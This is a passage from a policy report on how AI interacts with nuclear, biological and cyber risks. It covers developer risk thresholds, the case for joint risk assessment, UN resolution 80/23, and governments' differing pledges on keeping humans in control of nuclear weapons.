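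Governments keep the option of nuclear retaliation for a chemical or biological attack mainly for deterrence. In January 1991 President George H. W. Bush warned Saddam Hussein that Americans would demand the "strongest possible response" if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons. Iraq had chemical weapons and did not use them in that war, though it may have had reasons other than the warning. Scott Sagan argued in 2000 that such threats create a commitment trap. A leader who has hinted at nuclear retaliation may feel bound to carry it out to stay credible, even when it would be a terrible choice.

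Responses to actual chemical attacks have been much milder. After a nerve-agent attack in Salisbury in 2018, Britain blamed Russia and expelled 23 diplomats. After a sarin attack in Syria in 2017, the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base. It warned Russia first because Russian personnel were there. The Syrian case shows that a chemical attack can lead to military action close to another nuclear power's forces, though careful communication kept the situation under control. But neither attack killed people on the scale the doctrines address, so these responses are a poor guide to what a government would do after tens of thousands of deaths.

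The best-documented effect of AI on these threats is the help it gives people with basic training, which has only a weak connection to nuclear doctrine. This help would mostly benefit individuals and small groups, who have no territory for a government to threaten with nuclear weapons. Nuclear doctrine would apply only if the victim blamed a state, rightly or wrongly, for sponsoring them. A model that helped a state develop a new weapon would matter more directly, but Anthropic thinks its model has not crossed that threshold.

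### One model with several kinds of misuse

A single general-purpose AI model can contribute to several dangers. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. The public version blocks risky requests in biology and cybersecurity, and the company relaxes those blocks for vetted users. Anyone who stole the model, or found a general way around its filters, could get help in both fields. Anthropic reduces this overlap by using separate safeguards and vetting programmes for each field, but someone who stole the model could bypass them all.

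AI connects biological threats to nuclear risk indirectly. The Federation of American Scientists thinks AI is unlikely to enable non-state groups to build advanced nuclear weapons in the near term. A model with both biological and cyber capabilities would affect nuclear risk mainly through hacking, for instance of a network that carries warning data. It is well documented that the same model can have both capabilities, but this links biological and nuclear risk only if hacking can raise nuclear risk in the way described earlier in this report. There is no public case of someone using one model for both biological and cyber attacks.

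If two groups misused the same AI model, they would make each other's attacks worse only if both attacks affected something in common, such as a government that had to deal with both.

### Governments facing several emergencies

A pandemic could leave a government with fewer healthy staff and less attention for a nuclear crisis. COVID-19 was a partial test of this. In spring 2020 the virus infected more than 1,000 sailors on the American aircraft carrier *Theodore Roosevelt*, which spent about two months out of action. The French carrier *Charles de Gaulle* returned home early after a similar outbreak. Nuclear forces seem to have coped better. The head of US Strategic Command said in March 2020 that the pandemic had not affected its ability to carry out its mission, although he would have had good reason to say this even if it had.

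The COVID-19 pandemic disrupted nuclear arms control. In March 2020 the United States and Russia paused the on-site inspections under New START, which let each side check the other's deployed warheads, because inspectors could not travel safely. The inspections never resumed. Russia barred them in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty six months later. Governments also postponed the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty from 2020 to 2022.

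The war in Ukraine did far more than the pandemic to end nuclear cooperation between the two countries, but the pandemic had already kept each side from directly inspecting the other's arsenal for nearly two years when the war began. This is the only one of the four links in which a biological emergency has been shown to affect something that matters for nuclear stability, and it did so through cancelled inspections rather than panic or retaliation. AI would strengthen the link if it made large outbreaks more likely, which the uplift studies can't yet establish. It could also weaken the link by helping scientists develop vaccines faster.

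## Do assessments of one threat at a time miss the combined risk?

Most official assessments cover one threat and treat the others as constant. As a result, nobody is responsible for some of the links between threats, but that alone doesn't prove any assessment wrong. Joint studies have found errors when they examined one system closely, such as a bomber patrol or a missile-defence network. Broad expert meetings on AI and global risk have mostly collected links that specialists already knew about.

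### Who is responsible for which threat

No UN body has the job of assessing how nuclear, biological, cyber and other threats affect one another. The Security Council can discuss any threat to peace, and the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament and international security, covers all kinds of weapons, but neither regularly assesses risk. Most of the detailed work happens in narrower forums.

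| Threat | Main agreement or forum | Links it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Non-Proliferation Treaty, with inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency | Guidance on cyberattacks against civilian nuclear sites, but not against nuclear command |
| Biological weapons | Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors | Toxins, which the chemical treaty also covers |
| Chemical weapons | Chemical Weapons Convention, with inspections by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | Advisory groups on biology and on AI |
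| Cyberattacks | Voluntary UN norms and a permanent UN forum | Attacks on critical infrastructure, without singling out nuclear command |
| Weapons in space | Outer Space Treaty and a UN working group | A ban on nuclear weapons in orbit |
| Autonomous weapons | Expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | Conventional weapons only |

Some older agreements cover links better than the table suggests. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of signs of interference with their missile-warning systems that could create a risk of nuclear war. The promise applies whatever the source of the interference, so it would cover an AI agent as well as a radio jammer. The agreement has no expiry date, but the United States has no equivalent with China.

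New START also barred Russia and the United States from interfering with the satellites the other used to verify compliance. That ban lapsed with the treaty in February 2026, so the end of a nuclear arms control agreement also weakened protection for satellites.

*Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes a dispute in the expert group on autonomous weapons over whether to limit its work to "lethal" systems. China, Israel, Russia and the United States want to keep the word, which is in the group's mandate. Most other states want to drop it because it could exempt weapons that injure people or damage objects. The wording matters for nuclear risk because a drone that destroys an unstaffed warning radar may kill nobody, and so could be exempt. A compromise based on a Red Cross suggestion would make clear that systems without lethal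 effects are not excluded, and Israel and the United States initially supported it.

Even with that change, AI in nuclear early warning would fall outside the group's work, because the group operates under a treaty on conventional weapons and mainly discusses how the laws of war apply to them. Governments have started broader discussions of military AI elsewhere in the UN, but Bruun and colleagues find that many of these are still about agreeing on terms and identifying concerns.

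The main scientific assessments of AI also leave this subject out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), to which over 100 experts contributed, has sections on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons, but none on nuclear command. This is partly because the report covers general-purpose AI and the risks at the frontier of its capabilities, whereas much early-warning software does only one job. But a language model that advises a commander is general-purpose AI, so it would fall within the report's scope.

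The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is meant to complement assessments of broader concerns, including those of the UN's new Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. However, the General Assembly restricted that panel to non-military subjects. A government that relied on the report and the panel could therefore believe it had a full picture of AI risk without having any assessment of AI in nuclear command.

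### AI developers' thresholds

AI companies decide how strictly to guard a model by testing it against thresholds in separate categories. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework groups chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in one category and has others for cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

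OpenAI tracks a category of risk only if the harm would be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. It placed nuclear and radiological weapons on a second list, for further research. The nuclear parts of these frameworks cover whether a model could help someone build or obtain a weapon, but they set no threshold for the risk that a model would make a government more likely to use a weapon it already has.

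The same limitation applies to the safeguards against dangerous nuclear questions that Anthropic developed with the US National Nuclear Security Administration. The Federation of American Scientists considers this work a good example of cooperation between government and industry. Companies control military uses of their AI mainly through contracts and usage policies, and Anthropic and the US Department of Defense disagreed over those policies in February 2026.

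Separate thresholds could also miss a combination of abilities. Suppose a model falls just short of the threshold in both biology and cybersecurity. A person might use it to steal a laboratory's unpublished data and then interpret it, but neither test would measure the two abilities together. This is a gap in the method, but calling it an error would require evidence that such combinations add much to the danger.

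The frameworks partly address one common cause, theft of the model. OpenAI's framework requires stronger security for any model that reaches the High level in a tracked category, so a threshold in biology can also reduce the risk of cyberattacks.

### National risk registers

Britain publishes a National Risk Register based on a longer, classified assessment. The 2023 edition lists 89 risks, including a nuclear miscalculation that does not involve Britain, and generally describes a reasonable worst case for each. AI is on a separate list of chronic risks, which develop over a longer period. The public register therefore doesn't assess how AI would change the chance of a miscalculation, though the classified assessment may.

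In 2021 a House of Lords committee criticised the British assessment for treating risks too much in isolation. The public inquiry into COVID-19 similarly found in 2024 that officials had not adequately considered how risks were connected. The inquiry's finding is better evidence of an error than a gap on an organisation chart, because the inquiry could compare the country's planning with what happened. But one of the most serious mistakes was made within a single field, where officials relied heavily on a scenario of pandemic influenza and the country faced a coronavirus instead.

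The United States has come closer to assessing the link between AI and nuclear risk. A 2022 law required the government to assess global catastrophic risks, and in 2024 RAND published an assessment of six of them, ranging from asteroid impacts to nuclear war. It treats AI largely as something that could amplify other dangers, including nuclear war and pandemics, but RAND did not estimate how much AI increases the risk of nuclear war.

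### The Federation of American Scientists' project

The Federation of American Scientists set out to overcome divisions between nuclear experts, biologists, cybersecurity specialists and AI researchers, who, it found, often worked separately and lacked a common language. In 2025 and 2026 it held six roundtables with the Future of Life Institute, which also paid for the project. More than 300 people attended its workshops. The final report, *Converging Risks*, came out in May 2026.

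The organisers brought experts together, recorded their discussions and looked for recurring themes. They did not seek consensus, calculate probabilities or test predictions. This method is a reasonable way to find neglected questions, but it can't show how large a combined risk is, and repeated agreement among participants may only mean that they have read the same literature.

The main conclusion was that risk is shifting from separate domains to whole systems. The Federation of American Scientists expects AI to make crises less stable as people misread system failures and have less time to check, conflicts escalate from one domain to another, and leaders take steps they can't undo.

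These mechanisms are plausible, and specialists had described most of them before. The project also concluded, more cautiously, that AI makes existing kinds of attack easier and faster and connects technical systems more tightly to their effects in the world, but is "not currently creating entirely new categories of harm".

The project treated the domains more separately than its aim suggests. The final report mostly presents its worst cases one domain at a time, though it describes how false information could accompany a cyberattack or a military operation. The sixth roundtable was supposed to bring the domains together. But the project's web page, the Federation of American Scientists' *AI x Global Risk Nexus Project* (2025), lists six workshop memos, including two about nuclear weapons and none about bringing the domains together.

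The best argument for such meetings comes from a February 2026 roundtable with more than 60 participants, summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). Participants said that policymakers often don't understand AI models well enough to write precise rules, and that AI developers often don't understand nuclear operations well enough to predict how their products would behave in them.

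Delay is a good example. Software engineers usually try to remove it, and the US Department of Defense wants to adopt AI faster throughout the military. One panellist pointed out that slow communication through human channels can help calm a nuclear crisis. An engineer who did not know this might remove a safeguard and believe they had improved the system. Nuclear specialists have long valued time for deliberation, but the meeting may have made the problem known to people who could cause it.

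### What joint studies have found

The Federation of American Scientists draws on two theories about accidents in complicated organisations. Normal accident theory, developed by the sociologist Charles Perrow, holds that accidents should be expected in systems whose parts interact in unforeseen ways and are so closely connected that failures spread before operators can understand them. Researchers who study high-reliability organisations are more optimistic, citing aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where discipline and constant learning have made dangerous work remarkably safe.

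Scott Sagan compared the two theories using the history of American nuclear weapons. One of his cases is a bomber patrol over Thule Air Base in Greenland, where a radar scanned for Soviet missiles. American commanders worried that if they lost contact with the base, they could not tell an attack from a communications fault. From 1961 they kept a B-52 armed with nuclear bombs flying nearby so that its crew could check.

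On 21 January 1968 the B-52 on this patrol caught fire and crashed on the sea ice a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs aboard. Conventional explosives in the bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion. Sagan considered what would have happened if the aircraft had hit the base and a bomb had exploded. Commanders would have lost contact with the radar, the bomber and the base at the same time, and sensors would have reported a nuclear explosion. This would have looked much like the start of a Soviet attack.

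The patrol was a sensible way to improve early warning, and the bombs were designed to resist accidental detonation. Only an analysis of both together showed that the patrol, which was meant to guard against false alarms, could cause an extremely convincing one. Sagan found no sign that the planners had considered this danger, so it is a clear example of a risk that separate assessments missed.

Engineers have since developed more systematic ways to find such interactions. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, analysts first list the losses they want to prevent. They then draw a diagram of who controls what and what information each controller receives. Next, they ask how each action a controller can take could be dangerous, and then look for what could cause this.

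The table applies the third step to a hypothetical officer who tells leaders that an attack is under way.

| How the action could be dangerous | A possible cause involving AI |
|---|---|
| The officer does not report a real attack | Past false alarms have taught staff to ignore the program |
| The officer reports an attack that is not happening | One model misreads both the satellite and radar data |
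| The officer reports too soon | The program displays a conclusion before the second sensor responds |
| The officer lets a mistaken report stand | The program corrects its rating, but the display does not highlight the change |

In the last two cases, every component might do what its designers intended, so a test of each part would find nothing wrong. According to Leveson, the US Missile Defense Agency had analysts apply the method to a new defence system before deployment. They found so many ways for an interceptor to launch by accident that the agency spent about six months fixing them. Leveson invented the method, and the interceptors were not nuclear weapons, but her account shows that analysing a whole system can have practical results. The method gives no probabilities, so it can't show how large the combined risk is.

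Chemical-weapons specialists also found a possible gap in treaty declarations by considering chemistry and biology together. In 2011 the OPCW's scientific advisers set up a group on the convergence of the two fields. Companies were increasingly using enzymes and microbes to make chemicals, while the Chemical Weapons Convention required states to declare certain plants that produced chemicals "by synthesis". If this phrase covered only traditional chemistry, some plants using biological processes might escape declaration. The advisers recommended that the phrase cover any process designed to form a chemical.

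The most relevant result for nuclear risk comes from the war game by Schneider and colleagues, in which only teams with a cyber weapon used nuclear weapons. Neither a technical assessment of cyber weapons nor a nuclear exercise without them could have produced this result. The Federation of American Scientists recommends war games for studying how such threats interact, and discloses that one of its authors designs war games.

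No comparable study has shown that an official nuclear assessment is wrong because it leaves out AI. Outsiders can't see the classified assessments, and they have no record of a crisis in which AI played an important part. The successful studies show that this kind of error is possible and that analysts can find it before a disaster, provided they have access to the system's details.

### Is convergence too vague to test?

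A sceptic could say, with some truth, that "convergence" is only a new name for the fact that things affect one another. The Federation of American Scientists claims that failures are becoming more likely to emerge from interactions between systems, but it offers no count of past failures to test this. Almost any accident in a modern military would involve several systems and so could seem to support the claim.

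The narrower claims are easier to test. The same war game counted against the idea that a weakness in nuclear command makes leaders fire early. Researchers could also test whether officers detect fewer errors when one model interprets two sensors, or whether false warnings cluster in crises, as in the earlier probability example. If the results were negative, those links would deserve less attention, though the word is still useful as a reason to look for links.

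### Why specialists prefer narrow mandates

Specialists have good reasons to resist combining assessments of different threats. Inspectors need things they can count, such as warheads, tonnes of a chemical or kilograms of plutonium, and they can't count interactions between threats. The law bars people who know how nuclear orders are transmitted from discussing the details with a biologist or a software company. Biologists also have reasons to keep dangerous methods within a small group. And the more time experts spend on other fields, the less they have to find mistakes in their own.

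Arms-control history also supports dealing with threats one at a time. In the late 1960s, negotiators were discussing chemical and biological weapons together and making little progress. Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons first, and by 1972 governments had agreed on a treaty banning them, though a treaty on chemical weapons took until 1993. In 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev refused to cut nuclear missiles unless the United States also limited its work on missile defence. The next year he agreed to deal with intermediate-range missiles separately, and the two countries signed a treaty to eliminate them.

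States still use the scope of a negotiation to protect their interests. India, Japan and Singapore want the definition of autonomous weapons to cover only systems that identify, select and engage their targets. They warn that a looser definition could include guided missiles. Bruun and colleagues think such arguments over wording reflect a deeper disagreement about which weapons a future agreement should leave out. A negotiation that also included nuclear warning systems and satellites would give governments many more reasons to object.

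But a narrow mandate doesn't guarantee agreement. States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years without agreeing on new rules. Narrow treaties can also have serious weaknesses. States agreed on the Biological Weapons Convention quickly partly because it had no inspections, and the Soviet Union went on to run a huge secret biological weapons programme.

Governments can assess threats jointly and still negotiate about them separately. For example, the OPCW's advisers studied biology without asking governments to merge the chemical and biological weapons treaties. Secrecy is probably the main obstacle to doing the same for AI and nuclear weapons. A small group with clearance to see the warning software and the nuclear procedures would be much more likely to find a hidden interaction between them than a large public conference would. But outsiders could not check the group's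 conclusions, and it might be reluctant to criticise the organisation that gave it access.

### Older and larger causes of nuclear risk

Even a perfect assessment of AI would leave out most of what makes nuclear war possible. Large arsenals, territorial disputes and false alarms existed before modern machine learning. People who work on these problems may reasonably fear that AI will take money and attention from their work.

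A rough calculation supports their concern. Barrett and colleagues' median estimate for the yearly risk of a mistaken launch is 0.9%. Suppose, for illustration, that AI raised this by a tenth, to 0.99%. Removing AI's contribution would lower the risk by 0.09 percentage points, while halving the risk from all other causes would lower it by 0.45 points, five times as much.

But 0.09 percentage points is still about 1 chance in 1,100 each year of a nuclear attack that would not otherwise have happened. This added risk could also be easier to prevent, because governments are still deciding where to use AI, whereas decades of diplomacy have not removed the older causes. The figure of a tenth is invented, and AI's true effect could be much larger, close to zero or even beneficial. Leaving AI out of an assessment effectively sets its effect to zero without evidence for that value.

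## What have governments agreed, and where do they disagree?

Governments broadly agree that people should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. They have no binding agreement on AI in nuclear command. The UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on the subject in December 2025, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states voted in favour. Governments disagree mostly about what human control means in practice and who has the right to ask for it.

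### From the Pact for the Future to resolution 80/23

The Pact for the Future, which world leaders adopted at their September 2024 summit, deals with nuclear weapons and new military technologies separately. The leaders repeated that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and they promised to keep assessing the risks and opportunities of military AI. They set no rule for AI in nuclear command, so they largely failed to meet Guterres's request in *A New Agenda for Peace* to address the overlap between nuclear weapons and these technologies.

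Mexico took up the subject in July 2025, when it began consultations on a draft resolution. Its delegate told the First Committee in October that the text would cost the UN nothing and create no new process, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). The General Assembly adopted it on 1 December as resolution 80/23. Its main points are in UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025):

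- The Assembly demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, including those that use AI, until states have eliminated nuclear weapons.
- It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies under which such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It also asks them to tell relevant forums, voluntarily, how they put this into practice.
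- It stresses an urgent need for common understandings and confidence-building measures.
- It put the subject on the agenda of its next session, which began in September 2026.

The resolution is not legally binding, despite its use of the strong verb "demands". The Assembly did not ask anyone to keep AI out of nuclear command, and it included no deadline, definition or inspection. Its request for published policies is addressed to "nuclear-weapon States", which in UN usage normally means the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). The request may therefore not cover India, Israel, North Korea or Pakistan. The demand for human control names no states, so it applies to all nine nuclear-armed states.

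In the preamble, the Assembly lists several dangers described earlier in this report, including shorter response times, automation bias and intrusion. Switzerland voted for the resolution but abstained on one of the paragraphs listing them, because it thought the references to malfunction and intrusion confused general computer risks with those specific to AI. The criticism is reasonable, since the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 did not involve machine learning. But a rule on human control would help against both kinds of error, so the confusion does little harm to the resolution's main demand.

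### Why no nuclear-armed state voted for it

The First Committee approved the draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions (Reaching Critical Will, *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*). The full Assembly then adopted it by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against. By Kristensen and Korda's estimates, these six countries own about 92% of the world's nuclear warheads. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

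Russia gave the most detailed explanation. Its delegate told the First Committee that separating the nuclear uses of AI from strategic stability as a whole was counterproductive, and that such sensitive discussions should take place mainly among states with nuclear weapons. Russia also considered the text premature because governments had no shared definition of AI or of human control.

On 31 October, France delivered its *Explanation of vote* (2025) on behalf of the three Western nuclear powers. The only reason they gave for their vote was that the resolution did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. In the same paragraph they repeated their commitment to human control, which is at least as detailed as anything in the resolution.

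*First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (UN Transcripts, 2025) records that India abstained because it thought that the subject needed more discussion, that AI could improve nuclear command, and that nobody should stigmatise a whole technology. Its delegate also said that humans would make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

The only account of China's and Pakistan's reasoning is second-hand, from Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani of RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. They write that China's reasons were similar to those of the other nuclear powers. Pakistan objected that the resolution left out dangers that AI creates outside nuclear command, and that it overlooked differences in how states manage and disclose their systems. Israel and North Korea spoke about other nuclear resolutions on 30 October but did not explain their positions on this one.

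The complaint that the resolution neglects AI's benefits has some basis. The resolution mentions useful applications of AI in disarmament and its verification, but it does not mention better warning or communications. Australia made the same criticism but voted in favor, while Japan abstained because it wanted more balance between risks and opportunities. Both are American allies, and neither voted against the resolution despite sharing the concern.

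Egypt regretted that Mexico had given up much of the draft's ambition in search of common ground, and that nuclear-weapon states had still chosen to "turn their back". Mennesson and Harjani suspect that the nuclear powers also wanted to prevent even a non-binding text from creating expectations about their behaviour. If a later Mexican draft described the benefits of AI in warning systems, the votes on it would show how much their stated objection mattered.

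### The wider debate on military AI

On the day it adopted resolution 80/23, the General Assembly also voted on military AI in general and on autonomous weapons. The vote counts come from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025).

| Subject | For, against, abstaining | Nuclear-armed states against | Nuclear-armed states abstaining |
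|---|---|---|---|
| AI in nuclear command (80/23) | 118, 9, 44 | France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United Kingdom, United States | China, India, Pakistan |
| Military AI in general (80/58) | 167, 5, 5 | Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | None |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | 164, 6, 7 | Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | China |

France and the United Kingdom opposed only the nuclear text, which suggests they object more to the Assembly discussing their nuclear command than to UN work on military AI. The United States opposed all three texts.

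The United States opposed resolution 80/58 on military AI in 2025, although it had voted for a similar resolution in 2024 (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). Its delegation warned of a global regime with "centralized control over a critical technology". That is a strong description of a resolution that mainly invited states to a three-day meeting. But the American government now opposes even early steps towards international rules on AI, and it would probably have opposed a milder text as well.

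The meeting was to consider a report that the Assembly had requested in the 2024 resolution and Guterres had published in June 2025. The report collected governments' views on military AI other than autonomous weapons, which states already discuss elsewhere. That September, Guterres told the Security Council that "humanity's fate cannot be left to an algorithm."

States met in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026 for what the UN called an informal exchange. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes it as the first meeting of its kind under UN auspices. The United States did not attend. Most of the discussion was about conventional war, including the Maven Smart System, which had helped American forces identify targets in Iran earlier that year. Some participants warned that putting AI into nuclear command could lead to escalation, and many said that humans must make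 decisions on nuclear use.

The proposals in Geneva ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to voluntary exchanges of information. Russia strongly opposed binding measures, and the participants agreed only that they should probably continue discussions. South Korea suggested that states use the next few months to work out options for the General Assembly's autumn session. On nuclear risk, the exchange added little to resolution 80/23, but governments heard from experts on software that some of them will be asked to buy.

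### The missed target on autonomous weapons

Governments did not meet Guterres's 2026 target for a binding agreement on lethal autonomous weapons. UN talks that November ended with a decision to hold more talks but no firm commitment, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia, weakened the outcome. Governments have not settled whether any future measures would be legally binding.

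The target had already been slipping. In the Pact for the Future, leaders agreed to work towards an instrument without saying that it had to be binding. In December 2025 the General Assembly was still asking the expert group to finish the elements of an instrument so that negotiations could follow later. Concluding a treaty within a year of that request would have been unusually fast.

Support was broad. The Assembly's 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons received 164 votes, and Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports almost the same number for the 2026 text. But the expert group works by consensus, so a few governments can block a proposal that more than 160 support.

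Negotiators of a treaty on autonomous weapons would have had to write down what human control over a weapon requires. The treaty would not have covered nuclear command, but nuclear diplomats could have borrowed from its text. They will now have to start without an agreed legal definition.

### What happened under the nuclear treaties

Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty review it at conferences that work by consensus. In spring 2026 they failed, for the third time in a row, to agree on a final document, so the conference produced no agreed text on AI, whatever governments had proposed.

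The General Assembly's First Committee approved a Japanese resolution in October 2026 that refers to this failure and calls on nuclear-weapon states to meet their disarmament obligations. The vote was 150 to 7 with 25 abstentions, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). China, Russia and North Korea voted against it, and the United States and France abstained. Nuclear-armed states' resistance to such resolutions is therefore older and broader than their disagreements about AI.

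The 75 members of the separate Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons found it easier to agree. At their first review conference, which ended on 4 December 2026, they called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. They warned that AI in "nuclear command, control, communication and early warning systems" could increase the danger, as Head Topics' *UN nuclear ban conference urges human control of weapons* reports. This is clearer than resolution 80/23, which doesn't mention early warning by name, although most definitions of nuclear command include it.

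All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, so the member states agreed on a rule for equipment that none of them owns. The strongest argument for such a declaration is that it may slowly make some behaviour harder to defend in public, as supporters of the treaty hope the treaty will do for nuclear weapons in general. So far there is no sign that the declaration has affected how any government uses AI in nuclear command.

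### Pledges between governments

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement was one sentence in the accounts of their meeting, with no definition and no follow-up procedure. It still mattered, because China had not joined the earlier pledge by the three Western nuclear powers, and Washington and Beijing were barely discussing nuclear weapons at the time.

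France, the United Kingdom and the United States had used a broader formula since 2022, which requires human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The United States included this formula in the first version of a political declaration on military AI in February 2023 but removed it from the final version, published that November. The Trump administration renewed the US commitment in October 2025, when it joined the United Kingdom and France in repeating the formula.

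The same formula appeared in a document from the second summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, which South Korea hosted in Seoul in September 2024. The Netherlands had started this series of voluntary meetings in The Hague in 2023. About 60 governments endorsed the Seoul document, including Pakistan and the three Western nuclear powers, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed the final document, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

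| State | Public position on human control of nuclear weapons |
|---|---|
| United States | Human involvement in all actions critical to informing or executing a decision; also the 2024 statement with China |
| United Kingdom | The same formula, plus a 2022 promise of "human political control" at all times |
| France | The same formula |
| China | Human control over the decision, in the 2024 statement |
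| India | Humans would take decisions on use, in its 2025 UN statement |
| Pakistan | Endorsed the Seoul document in 2024 |
| Russia | Its doctrine leaves the decision to the president; it had made no official pledge about AI by early 2025 |
| North Korea | A 2022 law gives its leader sole command, but provides for an automatic strike if an attack endangers the command system |
| Israel | None, as it does not confirm that it has nuclear weapons |

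North Korea's law fits least well with the others. The "automatic" launch it provides for may well mean that officers would carry out orders they already have, and there is no evidence that a computer would launch the missiles. But the law shows that a government can insist on its leader's total control and still plan for a launch that the leader does not order at the time.

After Trump and Xi's summit in September 2026, the United States announced a US-China channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue, Axios reported. The Americans named the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while a Chinese statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November.

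An incident channel could help with an intrusion that nobody ordered, like those in July 2026, provided that the government concerned already knows about it. Unlike a pledge of human control, it gives officials something to do during a crisis. Its usefulness will depend on details such as who answers, at what hours, and whether companies must tell their government quickly enough for it to pass the information on. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly messages travelled. If the two governments wait for a similar shock before settling the details of the AI channel, it may not be ready for the first serious incident.

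### What does human control cover?

The three main formulas have similar wording but would lead to different rules. The table below applies them to tasks from the earlier invented example, in which software discarded an ambiguous radar reading before an officer could see it. These interpretations are open to dispute because no government has published a detailed list of what its pledge covers.

| Task | US–China statement | Western formula | Resolution 80/23 |
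|---|---|---|---|
| Software discards a radar reading | Not covered | Covered if the state considers filtering critical | Covered, but the required oversight is undefined |
| Software ranks the leader's options | Not covered | Probably covered | Covered, with the same uncertainty |
| A machine orders a launch | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Software routes a leader's order to missile crews | Not covered | Probably covered | Covered, with the same uncertainty |

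All three rule out a use of AI that nobody is publicly proposing, but they differ on the tasks for which militaries are considering it. The resolution covers these tasks so generally that a state could claim to comply by having an officer watch a screen.

The narrow formula could allow a system like Perimeter, often known as Dead Hand, which Soviet engineers built during the Cold War in case an attack killed the country's leaders. According to people who worked on it, officials had to activate it during a crisis. If it then detected signs of nuclear explosions and could not reach the general staff, it gave launch authority to a few officers in a bunker. Russian commanders have said that it remains in service.

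Perimeter would arguably satisfy the US–China statement, because a person would still have made the final decision. But the officers in the bunker would have relied on the system for almost everything they knew about the outside world. The Western formula would also require human involvement in the sensors and the rule for transferring authority, because both would count as critical to informing the decision.

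A leader could sign an order in advance to retaliate if certain sensors detect an attack, and a computer could later carry it out. The state could then say that a human made the decision and the computer only executed it. Resolution 80/23 leaves room for this argument because it says that systems must not "initiate" decisions. A rule would be much harder to evade if it required a person to confirm the order at the time of retaliation and to be able to stop it.

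Switzerland raised a version of this problem when it said that the resolution did not take account of what is specific to human control of nuclear weapons. Russia's complaint about missing definitions is therefore serious, but it is a weak reason to vote against a resolution that calls for common understandings. Biden and Xi agreed on the principle of human control without defining it first. Defining AI could take years, and a rule about who confirms a launch order wouldn't need a definition because it would apply to old and new software alike.

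### Who should set the terms, and where?

The argument for giving non-nuclear states a say is that a nuclear war would also harm countries not fighting in it. Most of these states have also promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty never to acquire nuclear weapons, and in return the nuclear powers promised to negotiate on disarmament. Non-nuclear states can reasonably object if the nuclear powers add a new danger without consulting them.

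The nuclear powers can reply that outsiders don't know how these systems work and may ask for the wrong thing. For example, a strict ban on software in early warning could remove a program that alerts officers when two sensors disagree. This argument supports technical talks among the nuclear powers, although they have not shown they can produce a result on their own. The five recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty meet regularly to discuss nuclear risks but had made no joint pledge on AI by the 2025 vote. Australia took a sensible middle position when it supported the resolution and encouraged Mexico to keep working with the nuclear-weapon states, which are ultimately responsible for managing the risks.

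No existing forum combines the right members with the right subject.

| Forum | Nuclear-armed states taking part | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| General Assembly | All nine | Its resolutions on this subject are not binding |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty reviews | The five recognised nuclear-weapon states | One objection can block a final document |
| Nuclear ban treaty | None | It has no influence over the systems concerned |
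| Autonomous weapons talks | All except North Korea | Conventional weapons only |
| Military AI summits | Several, but Russia did not attend the first two | Voluntary, with falling support |
| US–China dialogue | Two | Leaves out Russia, which has the most warheads |

The choice of forum also determines which risks governments discuss together. Russia wants to discuss AI in nuclear command as part of strategic stability, and Pakistan complained that Resolution 80/23 dealt only with nuclear command. The resolution would not apply, for example, to AI that helps a state find its rival's submarines. Both objections resemble the main argument for studying these risks together.

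A broader negotiation would fit the danger better but, like the missile talks of 1986, would be harder to conclude. It would also cover American missile defences and conventional weapons, which Russia has wanted to discuss for decades. So Russia may be right about the risk, and its argument may also help it delay a modest commitment.

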